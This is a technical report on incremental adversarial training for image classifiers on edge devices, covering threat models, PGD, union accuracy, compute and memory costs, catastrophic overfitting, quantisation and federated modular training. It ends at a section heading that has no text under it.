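# Incremental adversarial training on edge devices: what has been shown to work

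## What is being updated, and what counts as an incremental update?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to mislead. During training, an algorithm searches for small changes to the inputs that cause wrong answers, and the model then learns from the changed inputs with their correct labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts this among three classes of defence that have held up against attack so far. It also notes that adversarial training requires more computing and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

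The developer decides which alterations to train against before the model ships, but a model in a phone, camera, vehicle or sensor can stay in service for years while researchers and attackers invent new ones. Incremental adversarial training means training the deployed model a little further when new alterations appear, rather than building a replacement from scratch. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from image classifiers in research labs. Words like "robust", "online" and "incremental" describe quite different experiments in that research, so they need definitions first.

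### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The textbook case is a photograph with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. NIST also describes physical versions, such as printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier. Real attackers often use much cruder methods. In one case NIST cites, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, made with techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. Nearly all the experiments in this field instead create adversarial examples by solving an optimisation problem, which is a reason for some caution about applying their results to real attacks.

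A claim that a model is robust needs a threat model, which defines the limits on what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. For images, the limit on change is usually a distance. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ lets every pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest stay the same. Some attacks instead bend the image slightly (StAdv) or shift its colours (ReColor).

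NIST's white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers, though recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. For example, they may have the model's weights but not its training data.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. When the defence includes updates, that means rerunning the attack against the updated model. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), a critique of the Sabre defence, includes a useful check on attack results. An attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them, so the white-box threat model includes the black-box one. If a defence looks stronger against white-box attacks than against black-box ones, the white-box attack was probably run badly.

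### What adversarial training optimises

The usual mathematical statement comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an input with correct label $y$, and $L$ for the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of alterations $\delta$ that the threat model allows, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed alteration that increases the loss most. Training is the outer minimisation, which searches for weights that keep the average loss low even under these worst-case alterations.

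Solving the inner problem exactly is out of reach for a neural network of realistic size. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats this step:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

For each pixel, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to the limit.

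An invented classifier takes two pixels, computes the score $4x_1-3x_2$, and answers "stop sign" when the score is above zero. A picture of a stop sign with pixels (0.50, 0.60) scores 0.20, so the answer is right. In this example, PGD can change each pixel by 0.02 per step and by at most 0.03 in total. It raises the loss by lowering the score, so it decreases the first pixel and increases the second. One step gives (0.48, 0.62), which scores 0.06, so the answer is still barely right. Another step would reach (0.46, 0.64), but both pixels would then have moved by 0.04, so the projection pulls them back to (0.47, 0.63). That picture scores −0.01, so the classifier no longer answers "stop sign".

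Adversarial training now adjusts the weights using this altered input. Changing them from 4 and −3 to about 4.02 and −2.97 raises the input's score to roughly 0.02. Since (0.47, 0.63) is the worst point within the limit, no permitted alteration of this picture causes a misclassification any more.

Because this classifier is linear, one step of size 0.03 would have given the same result. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so PGD has to recompute it at each step. Training on the single-step version, the fast gradient sign method, takes much less computation but can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. Testing with the single-step attack does not reveal this loss.

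On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' best network classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest white-box attacks they ran. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the figure was above 89%. Both results are for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The formula offers no protection against alterations outside $\mathcal{S}$, a set the developer fixed before training started.

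### Three ways to count a correct answer

Clean accuracy, which some papers call natural accuracy, is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. For several attacks, one can report the average of the robust accuracies or the union accuracy, which counts an input only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) defines both measures in terms of error rates. Union accuracy fits an attacker who picks whichever attack works best on each input.

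Three made-up images and two attacks are enough to show the difference:

| Image | Under pixel noise | Under warping | Counts towards union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | yes |
| B | right | wrong | no |
| C | wrong | right | no |
| Accuracy | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest single-attack figure. It drops below that figure whenever the attacks break different images, as they do here.

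A model can be far less accurate against a union of attacks than against the attack it was trained on, so testing only the familiar attack can be misleading. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 model against $\ell_2$ attacks only. It kept 69.7% accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks, 28.41% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 2.08% under StAdv. Its union accuracy over those three attacks and ReColor, with gradients available to the attacker, was 1.24%.

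Mixing perturbation types can produce a stronger attack than their union allows. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for some linear classifiers, where an attacker who combines a little rotation and shifting with a little $\ell_\infty$ noise does better than one who must choose between them.

### Retraining, incremental updates and online updates

Full retraining means training the model again from its starting weights, on all the data and against all the attacks known by then. An incremental update continues training the deployed model for a short time, changing all or some of its weights. In the 2025 experiments of Dai and colleagues, the initial training ran for 100 passes over the data and each update ran for 10. An online update is an incremental update that uses data arriving while the model is in use.

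The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey, notes that people often use "incremental" and "continual" learning interchangeably, and *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) uses "continual" for training against a growing sequence of attacks. "Online" is more ambiguous. In *Online Continual Learning For Visual Food Classification* (2021), it means that the learner sees each new item once and need not wait for the rest of the data, whereas *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) allows unlimited reuse of samples stored in memory. Neither definition specifies where the training happens, so an "online" method may run entirely on a server. A vendor can also compute an incremental update in a data centre and send the new weights to the device.

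*MIST* (2026) points out that seeing each sample only once worsens catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. The ability at risk here is often robustness to an earlier attack. A common remedy is replay, which mixes stored or synthetic stand-ins for the old data or attacks into the new training.

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is one way to update only part of a model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced it for language models in *LoRA*. The original weight matrix $W_0$ stays frozen while two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, are trained, and the layer computes $W_0x+BAx$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the old one. After training, $BA$ can be added into $W_0$ so that the model runs as fast as before. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, $W_0$ has 262,144 entries, while a rank-4 adapter has 4,096.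 On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA shrank the stored update from 350 GB to 35 MB, but training became only about 25% faster because every input must still pass through the whole network. The experiments used data-centre GPUs and ordinary language tasks, with no adversarial training. The method applies to any dense layer, but its usefulness for robustness needs separate evidence.

### What prompts an update

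A new attack is the reason for updating that is closest to this report's subject. The data and the classes stay the same, but $\mathcal{S}$ has to grow. Withstanding the new attack may conflict with withstanding the old ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, in a simple statistical model, a classifier that must withstand both small $\ell_\infty$ changes and small $\ell_1$ changes (an $\ell_1$ limit caps the sum of all the pixel changes) can do no better than one that always gives the same answer. The features that survive one kind of change are the ones that the other kind can overwrite. Their theorem covers an artificial task, but in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training against several attacks at once also usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error, compared with training against each attack alone.

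An update may also adapt a model to new data conditions, such as when a camera moves from a warehouse to a street or summer turns to winter. The inputs look different but the labels stay the same, which continual-learning researchers call the domain-incremental setting. The update may have nothing to do with security, and the attacks may not have changed, but developers still need to check whether the model keeps its earlier robustness after adapting.

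Adding classes or moving to a new version of the model changes more. In the class-incremental setting, the model must learn new categories and still distinguish them from all the old ones. A new version may have a different architecture, and comparing its average robustness with the old version's can mislead. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, define a robustness negative flip as an input on which no attack succeeds against the old model but some attack succeeds against the new one. They rerun the attack against each version rather than reusing old adversarial examples. Suppose an old model withstands attacks on 50 of 100 images and its replacement withstands them on 55, but 4 of the original 50 now fail. Robust accuracy has risen by 5 points, but the flip rate is 4%.

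A robustness result for one of these changes is weak evidence about the others. A model that keeps its $\ell_\infty$ robustness through a change of season may still lose it when it is updated to resist warping.

### Continual adaptive robustness

*Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes continual adaptive robustness as a formal goal for defending against new attacks. It argues that researchers should study how to resist attacks as well as how to recover from successful ones. In the usual formulation, the defender trains a model, the attacker attacks it, and the defender loses if the attack succeeds. A real company, however, would patch its model. The paper considers three ways the need for a patch can arise: a research group publishes an attack, an adversary finds one privately, or the company's own security team discovers one.

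The version in the 2025 experiments is compact. Let $K(t)$ be the set of attacks that the defender knows at time $t$. It can only grow. With $P(x,y,h)$ as the altered input that attack $P$ produces against model $h$, the quantity to control is the union loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(h,t)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{P\in K(t)}\ell\big(h(P(x,y,h)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

If $\ell$ counts errors, this is one minus union accuracy. The defender sets two tolerances, $\delta_{\text{known}}<\delta_{\text{unknown}}$, and a grace period $\Delta t$. For a time $\Delta t$ after the discovery of any attack, the loss may reach $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$. Otherwise it must stay at or below $\delta_{\text{known}}$.

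Suppose a camera maker sets the tolerances at 65% and 90% and the grace period at seven days, and learns of a warping attack on 1 March. On 3 March, the deployed model may fail on up to 90% of images under the worst known attack. From 8 March, the limit is 65% again. These limits are roughly what the research supports, though they sound very lax for a security product. In the 2025 comparison on CIFAR-10, the best union accuracy over four attacks was 37.44%, achieved with full retraining.

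Full retraining can meet the definition, but the grace period $\Delta t$ cannot be shorter than the training. Training from scratch against all four attacks took Dai and colleagues between 13 and 61 hours, depending on how they chose the attack for each image, while one update with their regularised fine-tuning took about 3 hours. The vendor could instead train a single model for general resistance to unforeseen attacks and never update it. That takes no update time, but the loss stays high permanently. The position paper cites an earlier benchmark in which the best defence kept 3.3% accuracy on its worst attack, so $\delta_{\text{known}}$ would have to be close to 100%. Incremental updates are meant to take less time than full retraining and keep the loss lower than a fixed model would.

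Unlike the compact definition, the position paper also requires the defender to keep clean error below a fixed threshold at all times and to meet the looser robustness limit even against attacks that only the attacker knows. The 2025 version counts time only from when the defender discovers an attack, so a year of undetected use would not count. This makes experiments easier, but it ignores any harm to the camera's owner before the discovery.

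### What is different about an edge device

An edge device is a computer near the user with limited memory, computing power and energy. Examples range from a microcontroller in a sensor to a small GPU board in a vehicle. Adversarial training is difficult to run on such hardware because every training step includes a multi-step attack.

Labels are also scarce. The vendor has a labelled training set on a server, but the device receives a stream of unlabelled images, and the loss in the min-max formula needs the label $y$. If an attacker has altered an image, the device also has no clean original to compare it with. In a position paper, Dai and colleagues use the term "adversarial resilience" for the harder goal of updating a defence from such test-time inputs. The obstacles they list include missing labels, deliberate poisoning of the updates, forgetting, and the need to learn from very few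 examples. Continual adaptive robustness avoids the labelling and poisoning problems by assuming that the defender has the procedure for generating each new attack and can apply it to labelled training data. This assumption is reasonable for a vendor with a server, but much less so for a camera training on its own.

An attacker can also buy the same camera, take it apart and may be able to read the weights, unless the maker has protected the memory well. In NIST's terms, this is a gray-box attacker, who has the model but not the training data. That lack of data hardly hinders PGD, because its attack step uses only the weights, the input and its label. Tests against an attacker who can only submit queries are therefore too weak for a device whose memory someone can read. If a whole product line ships with identical weights, an adversarial example computed on one unit also works on the others.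 Letting each unit update itself would make the copies diverge, but that alone would be a weak defence because adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained models.

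## What does an adversarial update cost a small device, and how can the cost be cut?

A device that trains adversarially has to attack its own model before every weight update. With $K$ attack steps, each batch of images goes through $K$ forward and backward passes while the attack alters it, then one more forward and backward pass for the update. Ordinary training needs only the update pass, so ten-step PGD takes about eleven times as much computation, and a single-step attack about twice as much.

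Careful code can do somewhat better. The backward pass in ordinary training computes gradients for the activations (the outputs of each layer) and for the weights, and each set takes roughly as much work as a forward pass. An attack has no use for the weight gradients and can skip them. If a forward pass costs $F$, an ordinary update costs $3F$ and an attack step costs $2F$, so adversarial training costs

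$$\frac{2K+3}{3}$$

times as much as ordinary training. That is about 7.7 for ten steps and 1.7 for one.

*FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists layer figures for VGG16, a mid-sized image classifier, that add up to 20.1 billion operations for one forward pass over a batch of 64 CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training on that batch with a ten-step attack therefore takes about 460 billion operations. Ten passes over the 50,000 training images, the length of update that Dai and colleagues used, would take at least 46 minutes on a Jetson TX2, a small GPU board rated at 1.3 trillion operations per second, compared with 6 minutes for ordinary training. On a board rated at 0.1 trillion, the adversarial update would take ten hours. These times are lower bounds, because real code seldom reaches a chip's rated speed. They also assume that the device has room for 154 MB of labelled images.

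### Where the memory goes

Training has to keep four things in memory: the weights, a gradient for each trainable weight, the optimiser's running state (for momentum, one more number per trainable weight), and the activations from the forward pass, which the backward pass needs. Tang and colleagues estimate that these total 302 MB for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and 1,130 MB for ResNet34 on Caltech-256, a set of larger photographs in 256 classes.

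Such amounts fit in a phone with 8 GB of memory if other apps leave enough free, but they far exceed what a microcontroller has. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists three boards as typical, with between 340 KB and 1 MB of working memory.

Which of the four items takes the most memory depends on the layer. Training VGG16's first two convolutional layers needs 55.8 MB, most of it for activations, because each layer outputs 65,536 numbers for every image in the batch. The two layers have fewer than 40,000 weights between them, so at four bytes per number, their weights, gradients and momentum take less than half a megabyte. Layers 11 and 12 have 4.7 million weights between them, and the weights, gradients and momentum account for about 57 of the 59.3 MB needed. A low-rank adapter could save nearly 38 MB in layers 11 and 12, but almost nothing in the first two layers.

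When ordinary fine-tuning trains only the last layer, the backward pass can stop there, so the device can discard the earlier layers' activations. Adversarial training loses most of this memory saving because the attack needs a gradient for the pixels, so its backward pass has to cross the whole network however few weights are trainable. Purpose-built code could compress some of the stored data. For a frozen layer followed by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, one bit per value is enough to record which values were negative. But the device still has to store those bits for every such layer and every image.

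The attack steps run one after another and reuse the same memory, so increasing their number, $K$, multiplies the time but does not change the peak memory. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, measured the same peak of 1.39 GB for single-step training and for PGD training with averaged weights. Using fewer attack steps will therefore not make a model fit on a device with too little memory.

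### Fewer steps and reused gradients

Pan and Yao compared more than twenty training methods with the same network, schedule and data, training every model from scratch on a GPU. They tested the finished models with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks that has access to the weights. Here are some of the CIFAR-10 results, for ResNet-18 and averaged over three runs:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Time | Peak memory |
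|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 7,027 s | 1.39 GB |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 6,954 s | 1.30 GB |
| Single-step (FGSM-AT) | 69.2% | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 1,996 s | 1.39 GB |
| Single-step, random start (FGSM-RS) | 77.7% | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 1,902 s | 1.39 GB |
| Single-step, wider noise (N-FGSM) | 78.6% | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 1,941 s | 1.39 GB |
| Single-step, less label information (LIET) | 80.7% | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 2,605 s | 1.40 GB |
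| Single-step, gradient alignment (GradAlign) | 79.4% | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 5,612 s | 2.01 GB |
| Reused gradients (Free-AT) | 75.2% | 44.3 ± 0.2% | 1,979 s | 1.40 GB |

LIET comes within half a point of the best PGD result and takes 37% as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, it reaches 19.9%, compared with 19.8% for PGD with averaged weights, again in well under half the time. Plain single-step training does much worse, so most of LIET's benefit comes from what it adds to single-step training.

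Free-AT, from 2019, saves work by using each backward pass to improve both the attack and the model, since one pass can produce both the pixel gradient and the weight gradient. It replays each batch several times and makes fewer passes over the dataset to compensate. The drawback is that each alteration comes from a gradient for weights that have since changed. In the benchmark, its results are stable but no longer competitive. N-FGSM takes about the same time and memory and is more robust by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

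Some fast methods save time by using more memory, which is a poor trade-off on a small device. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from perturbations saved earlier in training. It is robust and stable, but its peak memory on Tiny-ImageNet is 18.6 GB, compared with 4.6 GB for PGD. Methods that store little between batches, such as N-FGSM and LIET, are more sensible candidates for edge devices.

### Catastrophic overfitting

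In the table, the random-start method has a standard deviation of 5.3 points. ELLE, another single-step method, averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Variation this large between random seeds usually means that some runs collapsed, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. This failure is the main reason not to adopt single-step training just because it takes less compute.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records how a ResNet-18 lost its robustness while being trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with plain single-step attacks, which allowed $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass over the data. Checkpoints at shorter intervals showed that the steep part lasted only about 75 batches, a fifth of a pass. Meanwhile, clean accuracy rose, and the model stayed robust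 to the single-step attack used in training.

A single-step test misses the collapse because the model has learned to make the single-step attack useless. The attack follows the gradient at one point near the original image, and after the collapse this gradient no longer points towards the changes that cause errors. Pan measured how closely the training attack's direction matched PGD's, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The score fell from 0.82 to 0.00 in the 100 batches around the collapse. From then on, the model was in effect training on clean images, since the attack's changes did nothing.

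A slightly stronger test can be just as misleading. Accuracy under a three-step attack appeared to rise to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the model. Shortening the acceptance test as well as the training attack would save energy, but it could hide this kind of failure.

Pan's explanation is that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does little to reverse the drift. He moved the weights in a straight line from their running average to their collapsed values, recomputing the training attack along the way. The loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value.

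Other researchers describe the collapse differently. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats it as overfitting to one specific attack and compares it to a backdoor, where a model learns to react to a trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the model almost completely forgets features shared between classes. These accounts are compatible with the drift, but none of them can yet be used to predict when a given run will fail.

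### Which remedies hold up

The oldest common remedy is to start each single-step attack from a random point. This often helps, but the spread of results in the benchmark suggests that it is unreliable. N-FGSM uses more noise and, according to *SORA* (2026), does not clip the result back to the limit. It adds almost no computation and was stable on all three of the benchmark's datasets.

GradAlign penalises a model when its gradients at neighbouring points differ, which is close to the symptom Pan measured. The method prevents the collapse in the benchmark, but the penalty is slow to compute. GradAlign was supposed to be faster than PGD training, but on Tiny-ImageNet it took 35,944 seconds, compared with 28,573 seconds for PGD.

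*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method with lower overhead, a penalty called AAER. The attack is meant to increase the loss, but on some images it lowers the loss instead. A few of these abnormal examples appear before the collapse. AAER suppresses them, and in the work's own experiments this eliminated the collapse with negligible overhead. The benchmark results partly support this finding. Combined with N-FGSM's noise, AAER was stable on CIFAR-10, at 47.4%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the combination reached 22.7% with a spread of 1.2 points, while N-FGSM alone reached 24.9%.

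Pan instead lets the drift happen and then undoes it. His method keeps a running average of the weights and tests the current model with ten-step PGD on held-out images after every pass. If accuracy falls too far below its best value, the average replaces the current weights. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this reset, but none of the four runs with it did, and the method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, level with PGD training. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.15%, slightly above PGD training, with about half the computation. The reset works only with a training loss that already keeps the average robust, and it failed when Pan applied it to plain single-step training. Pan also co-wrote the benchmark and LIET, so a replication by another group would be useful.

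For incremental updates, the acceptance test probably matters more than the choice of remedy. All these experiments trained from scratch, and the plain single-step runs that Pan tracked collapsed around the twentieth pass over the data. A short update might end before any drift builds up, but it might also start from weights that are already close to collapse, and even a small update can easily include 75 batches.

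The test runs ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images after each pass over 49,000 training images, which adds only about 9% to the computation of plain single-step training. However, the device needs those 1,000 images with their labels, and Pan's method also needs room for a second copy of the weights.

### Updating only the head or an adapter

Training only the classification head, the last layer of the network, is the cheapest form of ordinary fine-tuning. Piechocki, Capotondi and Kraft (2026), in *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator*, tried it on real hardware. They converted the rest of the network to 8-bit integers and ran it on a Hailo-8L, a chip built for running finished models, while a Raspberry Pi 5 trained the head in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. They did no adversarial training and ran no attacks. These are their CIFAR-100 results for ResNet18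 with one image per batch:

| Hardware | Time per image | Energy per image | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 alone | 92.9 ms | 526 mJ | 64.7% |
| Jetson Orin Nano (small GPU board) | 13.7 ms | 128 mJ | 64.7% |
| Hailo-8L with Raspberry Pi 5 | 6.0 ms | 39 mJ | 64.6% |

At that rate, one pass over 50,000 images takes five minutes on the combined system and 77 minutes on the Pi alone. Such an update could run overnight without the owner noticing.

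Adversarial training removes nearly all of the advantage of training only the head. By the earlier count, a ten-step adversarial update of every weight takes $23F$ of computation. Freezing everything except the head shortens only the final update, whose backward pass can stop at the head. That saves about $2F$, or 9%. If a backward pass to the pixels takes as long as a forward pass, each image would need about two seconds on the Pi, and one pass over the data would take 27 hours. These times are estimates from the ordinary timings, since Piechocki and colleagues did not measure them.

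The accelerator cannot take over this work in their setup because it runs the frozen layers only forwards. The backward pass stops where the accelerator's output reaches the Pi, so it never produces the pixel gradient that PGD needs. The Pi could compute the attack on its own 32-bit copy of the network, but that would cancel the saving. Alternatively, the device could download adversarial examples that the vendor had made in advance. This suits a frozen network quite well, because most of the weights in the model being attacked stay the same. However, the device would need to store the examples, and they would become outdated as the head changed.

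Low-rank adapters have the same problem. They reduce the memory needed for weight gradients and optimiser state, but computing the attack still requires a forward and a backward pass through every layer.

### Lower numerical precision

Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the memory for weights and activations by a factor of four, and many chips compute faster at that precision. But gradients vary so widely in size that an 8-bit format rounds the smallest ones to zero.

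*Secure and Private Machine Learning in Hardware* (Ganesan, 2024) presents EMPATIC, a method for reducing the cost of adversarial training. It groups similar training images and computes with the differences between images in each group. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, two similar inputs $x$ and $x+d$ give $Wx$ and $Wx+Wd$. The difference $d$ covers a narrower range than the images do, so it fits an 8-bit floating-point format better. Ganesan reports the same accuracy as training at higher precision.

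The speed gain comes from 8-bit floating-point units, which recent data-centre GPUs have but few edge devices do. Grouping also requires searching a stored dataset for similar images, so the method suits a vendor's server better than a camera that receives one frame at a time.

Piechocki and colleagues cite the Tiny Training Engine, which runs a complete training loop on very small chips, using 256 KB of working memory and 1 MB of flash. It combines 8-bit arithmetic with sparse updates, which skip the gradients of less informative layers. The memory figure is for ordinary training and does not apply to PGD, because PGD needs the pixel gradients that sparse updates are designed to avoid.

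### Training the network one module at a time

Splitting the network into modules and training them separately reduces memory use and the computation needed for the attack. The main experiments use federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model. Each device trains on its own data and sends weight changes to a server, which averages them.

*FADE* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to combine this with adversarial training. In each round, a device trained one randomly chosen module against attacks, using a small temporary output layer to compute the loss. In simulations with 100 devices and a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10, training the whole network adversarially on every device gave 64.7% accuracy on clean images and 33.3% under ten-step PGD by an attacker who knows the weights. When 20% of devices trained the whole network and the weaker 80% each trained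 one of two modules, clean accuracy was 65.4% and accuracy under attack was 32.2%. Splitting the network into four modules for the weaker devices lowered accuracy under attack to 29.3%.

FADE reported memory savings of more than 70% with four modules, but it counted only the parameters a device had to load. This can leave out nearly all the memory used in training, as it does for VGG16's first two layers. FedProphet, by an overlapping team, also counts activations, gradients and optimiser state, so its savings are more believable.

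FedProphet trains the modules in order. After the first module has converged, the devices freeze it and use its outputs, called features, as inputs to the second. The attack on the second module alters those features rather than the pixels. Training against this attack can still protect the whole network. Suppose that no permitted pixel change moves the first module's features by more than $\epsilon_1$, that no change of size $\epsilon_1$ moves the second module's features by more than $\epsilon_2$, and so on. If the last module withstands every change that can reach it, the network withstands the original pixel change.

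The training therefore has to limit how far each module's features can move. Tang and colleagues add a penalty on large features, which makes the loss curve upwards at least as steeply as a parabola of strength $\mu$. If no attack can raise the loss by more than $c$, the features cannot have moved far:

$$\|\Delta z\|\le \frac{g}{\mu}+\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\mu}+\frac{g^2}{\mu^2}}$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the movement of the features and $g$ is the size of the loss gradient at the unaltered features. The bound is very loose: with their $\mu$ of 0.00001, an illustrative $c$ of 0.1 and a gradient of zero, it allows a movement of 141. They find that the output layer usually adds curvature. To set the limit for the next module, they measure how far the features move and use an adjustable fraction of that distance. The robustness claim therefore rests on attacks against the finished network, not on this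 formula.

The results on CIFAR-10 are nevertheless good. Splitting each network into seven modules reduced the memory needed on any one device from 302 MB to less than 60 MB for VGG16, and from 1,130 MB to less than 224 MB for ResNet34. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a twenty-step PGD attack in which the attacker knows the weights and can make $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255. In the "weaker" settings, more devices had little memory and computing power.

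| Setting | Whole network | FedProphet | FedProphet, one module per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.7% / 56.8% | 77.8% / 59.2% | 71.7% / 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10, weaker devices | 79.7% / 56.8% | 76.5% / 59.5% | 71.7% / 57.2% |
| Caltech-256 | 46.6% / 19.8% | 45.0% / 19.7% | 14.7% / 7.9% |
| Caltech-256, weaker devices | 46.6% / 19.8% | 43.4% / 14.9% | 14.7% / 7.9% |

The last column matters most for a small device. FedProphet normally gives devices with spare capacity several modules to train together. Without this, clean accuracy on Caltech-256 drops from 45.0% to 14.7%. Powerful devices can make up for weak ones in the same fleet, but a fleet of only cheap cameras might not work on anything harder than CIFAR-10.

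FedProphet's training was 1.9 to 10.8 times faster than training the whole network, mainly because small devices no longer had to move data constantly between memory and slow storage. On CIFAR-10, it still took about 26 hours in the standard setting. These times come from emulated devices, for which Tang and colleagues took speed, memory and storage bandwidth from lists of real hardware, then reduced the available memory to at most 20% to imitate other running programs. Their CIFAR-10 list includes a Jetson TX2 and a phone's graphics processor. The Caltech-256 list includes laptop graphics cards with 16 GB, which are edge devices only in a loose sense.

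FADE and FedProphet both trained a robust model from scratch rather than updating an existing one, but the estimated compute and memory for an update look promising. To retrain only layers 11 and 12 of VGG16 against ten-step attacks on their input features, a device would run the earlier layers forward once without storing their activations. That takes 18.3 billion operations, and attacking and updating the two layers takes about 28 billion more. The total is about a tenth of the 460 billion needed for the whole network, and memory use stays below 60 MB. It remains to be tested whether changing two late layers is enough to resist a new attack on the pixels.

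### Robustness after conversion to 8 bits

A vendor can avoid training on the device by updating the model on a server and sending it out. For a microcontroller, the vendor usually then quantises the updated model, converting its weights and activations from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers. Users get whatever robustness remains after this conversion.

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, tested three small networks of the kind that run on microcontrollers: one for CIFAR-10, one that detects whether a person is present, and one that recognises coffee plant diseases. They trained each in 32-bit form, converted it to 16 and 8 bits, and ran ten attacks and six defences. The 8-bit versions were generally more robust than the 16-bit ones, which were more robust than the 32-bit originals. Adversarial examples made on the 32-bit networks transferred poorly to the converted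 ones.

Rounding can explain why quantisation sometimes weakens an attack and sometimes strengthens it. Suppose a layer rounds to multiples of 0.1 and its value for a clean image is 0.52, which becomes 0.5. An attack that raises the value to 0.54 has no effect, because 0.54 also rounds to 0.5. An attack that raises it to 0.56 produces 0.6, so rounding turns a change of 0.04 into a change of 0.1. Costa and Pinto saw this pattern in their networks, where quantisation reduced the effect of small perturbations and could amplify larger ones.

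In the experiments, adversarial training kept the images further from the decision boundary on average, even after conversion, and it needs no extra computation when the device is in use. Defences that clean up the input before classification did better against small perturbations but were not enough for larger ones.

Some of the apparent gain from 8-bit arithmetic may come from making attacks harder to compute. The integer arithmetic has no usable gradient, so Costa and Pinto ran their gradient-based attacks on the 32-bit network and transferred the results to the 8-bit one. They attacked the 8-bit network directly only by querying it, with or without access to its class probabilities. They also note that some attacks' gradient estimates exploded or vanished. An attacker who reads the weights from a device and builds a good differentiable imitation of its rounding might do better.

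Huckelberry and colleagues are less optimistic in their survey from the same year. They describe quantised models as about as robust as the originals and say that little is known about how compression affects robustness.

More recent measurements by Piechocki and colleagues, which cover only clean accuracy, show that the loss from running frozen layers in 8 bits depends heavily on the network. On CIFAR-100, ResNet18 lost almost nothing. MobileNetV3, a network designed for phones, fell from 68.3% to 55.5%, even with the best correction method they tried. If a vendor tests an adversarial update in 32-bit form but ships it in 8-bit form, the tests don't show how well the shipped model performs.

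## Can a deployed robust model be fine-tuned to a new attack without losing the old defences?

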